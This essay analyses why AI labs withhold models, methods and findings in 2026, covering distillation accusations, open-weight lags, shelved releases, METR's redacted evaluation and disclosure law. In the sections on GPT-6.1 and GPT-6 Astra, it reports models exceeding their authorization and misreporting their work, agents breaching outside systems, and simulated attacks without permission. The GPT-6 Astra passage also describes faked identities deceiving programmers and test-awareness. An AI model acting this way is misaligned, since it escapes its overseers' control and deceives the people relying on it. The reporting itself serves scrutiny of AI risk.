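When staff leave a lab, they take some knowledge about training models with them. Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with large language models to build something like GPT-3, and a company can hire people who have it. The research firm SemiAnalysis mentions a "Mistral exodus" from Meta's AI lab in 2023, when researchers left for the French startup Mistral. By that December, Mistral had released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that anyone could download. In 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer on charges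 of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Rivals can also rediscover a secret, especially if it builds on old ideas. Researchers had known about mixtures of experts for nearly 30 years, and Google published a paper on a large language model of this type in 2021. A competitor could have thought of trying the design without a leak, though OpenAI's engineers still had to make it work at GPT-4's size.

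Published work from other labs fills many of the remaining gaps, which makes one lab's secrecy less useful. EleutherAI assembled its own training data because it couldn't get GPT-3's, and Meta then used part of that collection for OPT-175B. In 2022, DeepMind published research on how much data a model of a given size should learn from. Cottier estimates that this cut the computing power needed to equal GPT-3 by about two-thirds. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several groups, including the nonprofit Ai2, that still release their data and code along with their weights. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, partly because its founder thinks secrecy gives only a brief advantage.

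### Distillation and the 2026 accusations

A rival can distill a stronger model, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, without having the weights or a description of the method. It needs only the kind of access the developer sells to everyone, and enough skill and computing power to use the answers well.

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), Moonshot had allegedly collected millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models, and Z.AI billions of tokens. The companies reportedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers that concealed where requests came from. Some of their prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind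 an answer, which developers often hide.

The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but didn't say the government had directed it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In the advisory, the agencies recognize distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, so the dispute is partly about how the companies got access.

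It is also unclear how much distillation explains. The advisory called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models, and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data obtained this way. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a weaker claim in April. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities but sold for less.

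The published figures can't show whether secrecy slowed rivals. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much better the resulting models became. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do for their own models.

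The timing suggests that distillation isn't the whole explanation. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first public model to reach the same score. Two months may be long enough to collect Claude Fable 5.1's answers and use them in the last stage of training, but it is probably too short to build the whole model. Moonshot could have used answers from older Claude models earlier in training, though those would have helped less in matching the new one.

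A lab could prevent distillation of its best model by not releasing it, but it would lose the revenue. As a cheaper defense, the three agencies suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. Customers whom a lab suspected by mistake would then also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models show how closely others follow the leading labs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best open-weight model from a US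 company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on a related index and projected that the gap would close around December 3. On that day, Raschka measured the gap at three months. The forecast was partly a joke, but it is a good warning against assuming that a trend will continue in a straight line.

Other measures mostly give somewhat longer lags. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from Epoch AI, found an average lag of four months since January, up from three in an analysis the previous October. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results may be more accurate,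 because developers can tune a model for public tests.

Secrecy can have delayed open-weight developers by at most the length of these lags. If the leading labs had published everything, copying alone would have let these developers catch up but not get ahead. Differences in money, chips and skill must also account for some of the lag. The true lags may be longer than the public ones because, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

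The leading closed labs are much closer to each other than to open models. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks that scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index. Those differences are well within the index's margin of error, while the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points. All three companies hide most of their methods, but none had gained a visible lead over the other two by doing so.

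### What a few months are worth

Even a short delay can be worth a lot to a business. Suppose, in the earlier inequality B > m × v, that publishing a method would again bring a lab $20 million in benefits but would shorten its lead by only half a month, about as much time as Cottier thought published code would have saved Meta. The lab should then withhold the method if a month of lead is worth more than $40 million, which is plausible for a company with a very popular product.

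The lab can also renew its lead with each new model. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it. A lab that stays four months ahead can therefore keep charging more for whatever only its newest model can do. Secrecy may not be the main source of that lead. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI's most durable advantages were its users, its engineers and its ability to keep advancing.

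A delay helps safety only if it gives people enough time to prepare and they use it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag between closed and open models as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar result that October using a different index.

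A few months is enough time to fix many software flaws, but some defenders need longer. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each new model may also bring new dangers, so successive delays don't necessarily add up to more time to prepare. A hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable equipment gets a few months' warning of each new danger.

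The race argument also depends on a long lead. In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six months for safety work on a nearly finished system, so a two-week lead would be almost useless for that work. If a month of lead were worth $100 million, those two weeks would be worth $50 million to the business. A lab can therefore have a strong commercial reason to hide a method even when the delay is too short to make anyone safer.

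If a leading lab released the weights of its best model, defenders would immediately lose their four to seven months. Publishing only the method would help rivals less, because they would still have to pay for the training run. On Cottier's estimates, a well-funded rival would finish perhaps a few weeks sooner.

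## Whether safety has become the main reason

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever predicted that danger would one day overtake competition as the main reason for secrecy at AI labs. By late 2026 this seems to have happened for some decisions about releasing models and for a set of findings about encryption. What labs say about how they train their models shows little sign of it.

### o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It reasons in text, called a chain of thought, in which it tries an approach, finds mistakes and starts again. OpenAI hid this text from users and showed them a model-generated summary.

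OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives a safety argument for hiding a model's reasoning from users. A developer who can read the reasoning might notice, for example, that the model is trying to manipulate someone. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, so OpenAI didn't want to train the model to keep its reasoning polite or within company policy. But reasoning without that training may contain things users shouldn't see, so OpenAI kept it private.

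OpenAI then said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model, but it didn't rank them. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He was "not at all happy" with the decision, because he builds software on such models and wants to understand their answers.

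An OpenAI executive soon confirmed his interpretation. In a question session on Reddit in January 2025, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, said that showing the whole chain of thought "leads to competitive distillation." DeepSeek had released R1 with its reasoning visible eleven days earlier. Within a week of the Reddit session, OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of its models' reasoning.

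OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning annoyed some customers, who paid for the hidden text as well as the answer. Hiding the reasoning also made o1 harder to copy, though R1 matched o1-preview on some tests four months later.

The safety argument is a better explanation for why OpenAI left the reasoning untrained than for why it hid the reasoning. OpenAI printed several raw examples in its announcement, and it could have shown the rest to developers who agreed not to make it public. Competition probably mattered at least as much as safety in the decision to hide it.

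### OpenAI's return to open weights

In the same Reddit session, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he said not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models that anyone could download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI, the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a reasoning model it was selling.

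OpenAI first trained a copy of the larger model on biology and hacking tasks to see how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make it. It concluded that the copy still fell short of the level that its safety policy treats as high risk. Releasing the model is therefore consistent with Sutskever's view that openness is good for models below some level of capability. It is also consistent with a commercial motive, since a Chinese competitor had won a lot of attention by giving its model away.

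The release is more informative about OpenAI's earlier secrecy. Developers could read the raw reasoning of both models, though OpenAI advised them not to show it unfiltered to ordinary users. So OpenAI could leave a model's reasoning untrained without hiding it from developers. The models also weren't OpenAI's best, so rivals had less to gain from copying their reasoning.

OpenAI's model card also gave the larger model's size (about 117 billion weights), its number of layers, and the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train it. OpenAI had refused to disclose the same kinds of details about GPT-4, which was weaker than this model on most reasoning tasks. OpenAI evidently didn't think such numbers were dangerous in themselves. But it didn't publish the training data or the full training recipe.

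### Mythos and the comparison with GPT-2

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic described it as a general-purpose model whose skill with complex software also made it good at finding security flaws. It had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, and an attacker could use the same skill to break into systems.

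Anthropic offered the model to members of Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. According to Fortune (2026), the members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

Some critics were reminded of GPT-2, where the fears turned out to be premature. But Anthropic was describing software flaws that its model had already found, and the companies responsible for the software could confirm that they were real. In 2019 OpenAI was guessing how people might use fake text, for example in propaganda, and nobody could check that yet.

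Critics also suspected that Anthropic withheld the model as marketing. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that this was its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public. The card showed customers and investors how far ahead Anthropic was. But Anthropic could have had both publicity and sales by releasing the model, so a wish for attention doesn't explain why it held the model back.

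A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. Anthropic charged participants $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A lab without enough chips to serve everyone might well restrict such an expensive model to a few dozen large organizations and cite only the risk of cyberattacks as its reason. Outsiders couldn't see how much spare capacity Anthropic had.

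Still, a lab that is short of chips can raise its prices or limit how much each customer uses, without turning everyone else away. Anthropic's next step also fits the safety reason somewhat better. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A chip shortage alone would not have required Anthropic to make the model safer first.

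Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best coding model. In return, it gained publicity and good relations with some very large companies, and distillers had fewer chances to collect the model's answers. I think safety was probably the main reason for holding back, but doing so cost Anthropic fairly little money.

OpenAI soon had a similar problem. In August it slowed the release of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, and moved testing into isolated environments while it improved its security. It released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

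### Moonshot's filtered model

The Chinese lab Moonshot tried to make its model less dangerous instead of withholding it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights in November, less than two weeks after launching the model.

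The filter didn't remove much of the danger. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%. Without the filter, the new one would have scored 57.5 points higher, and the filter removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. A model that is good at programming can apparently work out a lot about hacking without having read about it, which is consistent with Anthropic's explanation of Mythos. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

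Moonshot made a real but modest sacrifice by accepting a lower score on a test where developers like to do well, and it kept the advantages that a challenger gets from openness. Moonshot and Anthropic may both have been right about their own models, since by October defenders had had six months to fix the flaws that models like Mythos could find. Otherwise, either filtering the data was not enough to make publishing the weights safe, or Anthropic was too cautious about Mythos.

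### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

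This danger differs from misuse or a race between labs because the model itself might do harm while working for an honest user. OpenAI had recent reasons to worry about it, since one of its agents had got into an Australian government health portal in June and others had breached Hugging Face in July.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, mentions that the decision left OpenAI without its new model the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call the announcement a publicity stunt but doubted it was one, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so a company trying to please them would have chosen another subject.

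If safety were only a cover, OpenAI would have released the model, so this case is strong evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence against a commercial motive, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. A business that used the agent on its own files would probably not renew its subscription. After the summer's accidents, another could have cost OpenAI more than delaying the launch.

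The cost was also limited. OpenAI went on selling GPT-6 Astra and kept the canceled version's base model for later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two of sales of an improved model.

Jain said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. But on the day OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which had met that bar. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It also invented identities to deceive programmers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's bar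 may therefore be lower than Jain suggested, even though it was high enough to stop GPT-6.1.

Jackson approved of the decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. OpenAI had strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market, and although it chose caution this time, its competitors might not.

### The findings about encryption

The strongest case for safety as the main reason for not publishing came in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

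They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat and didn't affect post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Switching to it is the remedy but takes a long time. The two companies brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

In the earlier invented example, withholding a method left defenders unprepared, so each month of misuse did more harm. That problem is much smaller here, because the labs and the government could tell everyone to change their encryption without explaining how to break it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies backed the government's call.

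Anthropic's choice of what to withhold also fits a fear of misuse. Caputo and colleagues note that earlier the same week, Anthropic had published a possible line of attack on post-quantum encryption that outside cryptographers judged impractical. The weaknesses it withheld were in systems that people rely on now. A lab that mainly wanted to keep its research from competitors would have had as much reason to withhold both, and one that mainly wanted fame would have published the weaknesses, which were more alarming.

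The missing dates are a little harder to explain. Publishing them would hardly help an attacker, but it would show other labs how capable the unreleased models were and when. It would also let outsiders check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly."

Withholding the findings also had drawbacks. The companies gave up scientific credit for what may be major discoveries, and other cryptographers couldn't check them. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of mixed messages in which the price of Bitcoin plunged and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

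### A reported request from the NSA

It is unclear how much of this restraint was the companies' own choice. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote on December 4 that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, before rumors of a broken cipher spread online. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime." Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed the reports on December 8 and said it wasn't slowing AI.

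The companies announced no pause, but they said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. This makes the case weaker evidence about their motives, because a company that cared only about money would also hesitate to publish something the NSA wanted kept secret.

The joint statement defended the research with an argument from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She wanted careful disclosure but not slower research. (She also co-founded Duality Technologies, a company that sells products based on cryptography.)

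Her argument for doing the research is convincing. Two labs had found weaknesses separately, so a third may soon find them too, and a pause in the United States would leave defenders knowing less than they could. But her argument is little help in deciding how long to withhold the results. If others can find the same weaknesses, secrecy helps only until they do, which could easily be sooner than the years many organizations need to replace their encryption.

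### Which reasons outsiders can check

| Decision | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding o1's reasoning | The few raw examples OpenAI published | How often the rest contained anything harmful |
| Releasing the gpt-oss weights | How dangerous the models become with more training | What data the models learned from |
| Limiting Mythos | Flaws it found, once the software's makers confirmed them | Whether Anthropic had the chips to serve more customers |
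| Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro | The score of the published model | The higher score without the filter |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The behavior of related models on sale | The test results that led to the decision |
| Withholding the encryption findings | Very little, except for officials who saw them | How serious the weaknesses are, and when the labs found them |

Of the models that labs held back, Mythos has the best independent evidence of danger, because some of the companies that received it were Anthropic's competitors. Google and Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate a rival model's abilities, and they could check whether it found flaws in their software. They couldn't tell whether the danger was Anthropic's only reason for holding it back.

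The encryption findings, by contrast, may be the most dangerous of all. The public is also least able to check that danger, because an outsider who could verify the weaknesses might also be able to exploit them.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine OpenAI's models and safeguards on site. This came too late to help the public judge the decision about GPT-6.1 when OpenAI made it.

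### Restraint over methods

Labs have developed a fairly consistent way of holding back models for safety. They name a danger, limit or delay the model for a few weeks or months, and release it or a safer successor when they think they have dealt with the danger. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and OpenAI with both versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage from training to release, and OpenAI says its stricter requirements have slowed its launches.

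Nothing similar has happened with training methods. OpenAI credited o1's abilities to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but didn't describe it in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, and didn't name a danger as the reason. DeepSeek published a comparable method four months later. Anthropic cited its competitive advantage 27 times when Stanford's researchers asked it about undisclosed details in 2025. None of these labs seems to have said which danger would have to pass before it published the method behind its best model.

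The encryption case is a partial exception, because the two companies have a specific safety reason for withholding their methods of finding weaknesses in cryptography. But those methods may include general techniques for getting better results from a model, which would also be valuable to competitors, and the joint statement doesn't distinguish these from techniques specific to cryptography.

Concern about an AI race could justify more secrecy about training in 2026 than in 2023. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called for slower AI development in September, and someone who wants the field to slow down shouldn't publish methods that would speed it up. But while a lab can test a model for hacking skills or deception, it has no comparable test for how much publishing a method would speed up a race. It can therefore keep the method secret indefinitely without showing that the danger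 is real.

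## How outsiders can check a safety reason

To prove that a method is too dangerous to publish, a lab would have to explain the danger, and the explanation could cause some of the harm. Outsiders therefore need a way to check the lab's reason without making the information public. There are four main ways, and a lab or a law can combine them.

| Method | Who sees the information | Who decides what the public learns | Where it can fail |
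|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential access | A few outside evaluators | The evaluators, within limits the company sets | Evaluators need the company's goodwill to get in again |
| Disclosure to a regulator | Officials | The law and the officials | Officials may lack the skill to judge the information, or never ask for it |
| Justified redaction | Nobody outside the company, though readers learn what kind of thing is missing and why | The company | The justification can be too vague to test |
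| Publication after a fixed delay | Everyone, once the delay is over | Whoever sets the date | The company extends the delay, or the information comes too late to matter |

Before publishing a software flaw, security researchers give the software's maker a set period, often 90 days, to fix it. An AI lab could similarly promise to publish a model's size and computing power 18 months after release. Rivals matched GPT-4 in about a year, so they would learn little from such figures by then. A lab that still refused to publish them would probably have some other reason, such as the risk of a lawsuit. Outsiders can't use a delay to tell whether a lab feared a race or lost sales, because both fears fade as the method ages. A delay also doesn't suit lasting dangers, such as instructions for making a weapon.

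### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried using confidential access to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a lab's models help build their successors, the lab could advance faster than anyone can check its work.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing on October 29. The team put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

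METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Progress on a score that combines many benchmarks had sped up 1.9 times, but other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

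Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The missing evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts.

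### One reason for two purposes

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason fits a safety motive and a commercial motive equally well, because either would lead Anthropic to redact the same information. Suppose a redacted figure showed that one kind of change to training had doubled Anthropic's efficiency. A rival who saw it might save months of experiments. Anthropic would lose part of its lead and some revenue, and the rival would get closer to AI that automates research, which is the danger METR was there to assess.

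Anthropic has been fairly open about having both safety and commercial motives for withholding information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, argued on X that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that other labs could use them to speed up. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had also given two reasons for sharing information with evaluators that the company wouldn't publish. Some of it could help "malicious actors", and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information." This explanation is more helpful than McCandlish's because it identifies computing power and training as commercial secrets.

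METR might have learned more about Anthropic's motive if it had finished checking how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Bostrom's argument for secrecy works only if the leading lab uses its lead to work on safety, so the division of computing power is close to the evidence a skeptic would want. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, but dropping it made the company's concern about a race harder to verify.

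### What METR could still report

METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they usually can't tell when a company withholds information. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's redactions mattered much less. Sato, answering a reader's question for METR, said they covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none had affected the conclusions.

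METR could also compare what Anthropic said in public with what it said in private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

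The difference matters because Anthropic uses measures like this to decide when a model needs more precautions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

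METR had been blunter about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which suggests that an evaluator can criticize the company that gives it confidential access. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no."

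That report had another problem, which a rule about redactions wouldn't catch because it doesn't cover evidence that was never in the public document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic hadn't asked for comments on any specific redactions, but that its report relied heavily on evidence it didn't include. METR didn't review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

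### Evaluators who depend on the company

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But METR still needs companies to give it access, and it has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the project's design. One result was a "silent exit option" for the companies taking part.

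Voluntary access also lets a company choose its inspectors. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September, a month before Anthropic announced METR's "employee-like access," the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Employees could tell outsiders what a company wants to withhold, but confidentiality agreements often prevent it.

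Readers know what a financial auditor's signature means because auditors apply settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI has no such rules, and that companies don't make standard claims about it that anyone can clearly verify. Better access wouldn't solve this more basic problem. Cotra ran the process behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and values outside evaluators, but she doesn't think society can develop safety standards from expert judgment whose basis it can't see.

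METR's assessment supports her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team wasn't unanimous about the result. A second group of evaluators might have read the same data differently. Giving such a group the same access would let it check METR's judgment without revealing the data to rivals.

### A request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She wrote that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

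Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but not from a committee that has to scrutinize the risks. He also thought White's answer added to concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety."

This was a little unfair, since White's reason could have been about safety as well as competition. But the request is a good test of both motives. A lab that fears a race and a lab that fears lost sales both want to keep information from rivals, but members of Parliament don't build AI models, so neither lab has an obvious reason to keep it from a committee that can keep a secret. The remaining worry is a leak, which White didn't mention.

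### California's rule on redactions

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

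SB 53 requires developers to explain redactions, but only in documents they publish to comply with the law. It wouldn't have helped much with METR's report, which METR published itself. The law also doesn't require a lab to disclose a model's size, computing power or training method, so a lab can leave these out without giving a reason.

The law also requires large developers to regularly give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a subject close to the one METR studied. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The state could learn of a danger from them, but the developer decides how much evidence to include.

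Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks laws like SB 53 are the right place to start because they will produce the evidence needed to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that, by his own estimate, powerful AI may be only a year or two away, while governments move slowly. His plan also requires the evidence to reach the people who write the rules, and Anthropic has now refused to give some of it to a parliamentary committee.

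### What the EU collects

The EU's AI Act gives authorities the right to see much of what the GPT-4 report left out. The developer of a general-purpose model must document its architecture, number of weights, training method, computing power and known or estimated energy use, along with information about its data. It must hand this over if the EU's AI Office asks. Officials have to keep trade secrets confidential. (Developers who release their models under a free and open license are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk.")

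Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories with the most powerful models also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model's risks.

| Information | SB 53 | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Size, computing power and training method | No duty to disclose | AI Office, on request |
| Sources of training data | No duty to disclose | Public summary |
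| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | AI Office in full, and a public summary if needed to deal with the risks |
| Assessment of a model's risks | Public summary, with redactions | AI Office in full, and a public summary if needed to deal with the risks |
| Serious incidents | State emergency office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Under the EU's rules, therefore, the objection that any disclosure helps rivals doesn't hold for disclosure to officials, who can learn how many chips trained a model without telling another lab. But the public can't see whether the AI Office has asked for the details, understood them or found the company's reasons convincing. The main exception to this secrecy is the duty to publish a summary of the training data. This duty was written largely for copyright holders, and it covers the information that labs have most reason to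 hide from them.

### Whether a company can cite both reasons

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to say which reason mattered more. SB 53 lists both trade secrets and public safety as grounds for redaction, and a developer can cite both for the same redaction. The explanation "This could accelerate other developers" would fit under either. The EU code lets companies remove material from their public summaries both to keep safeguards effective and to protect sensitive commercial information. Companies don't have to give the public any reason for withholding details that go only to the AI Office.

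Under SB 53, trade secrecy alone is enough to justify withholding information, so a company has no legal need to invent a danger. If it cites only trade secrets, readers can probably believe it, much as they can believe Anthropic when it tells Stanford's researchers that it withheld something for competitive advantage. But citing public safety as well makes the company look better and has very little downside.

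A stricter rule could require the company to give a separate reason for each redaction and say who would gain from the missing information. If attackers would gain, an evaluator can test whether the information helps them. If the people who would gain are those who might sue, the reason isn't safety. The hard case is still the one in METR's report, where rival labs would gain. In that case, the company could say what it is doing with the time it gains and let an evaluator check. That would mean finishing something like the review of computing power that Anthropic dropped.

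### Sharing figures with rivals

A lab can also publish information so that other labs will read it. If labs wanted to agree on limits to AI capabilities, each would need to know how capable the others' models were. They could compare figures such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

For a text of N tokens, if p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next,

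perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity would be a flawed basis for a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. Labs could stay within the limit and still build much more capable models.

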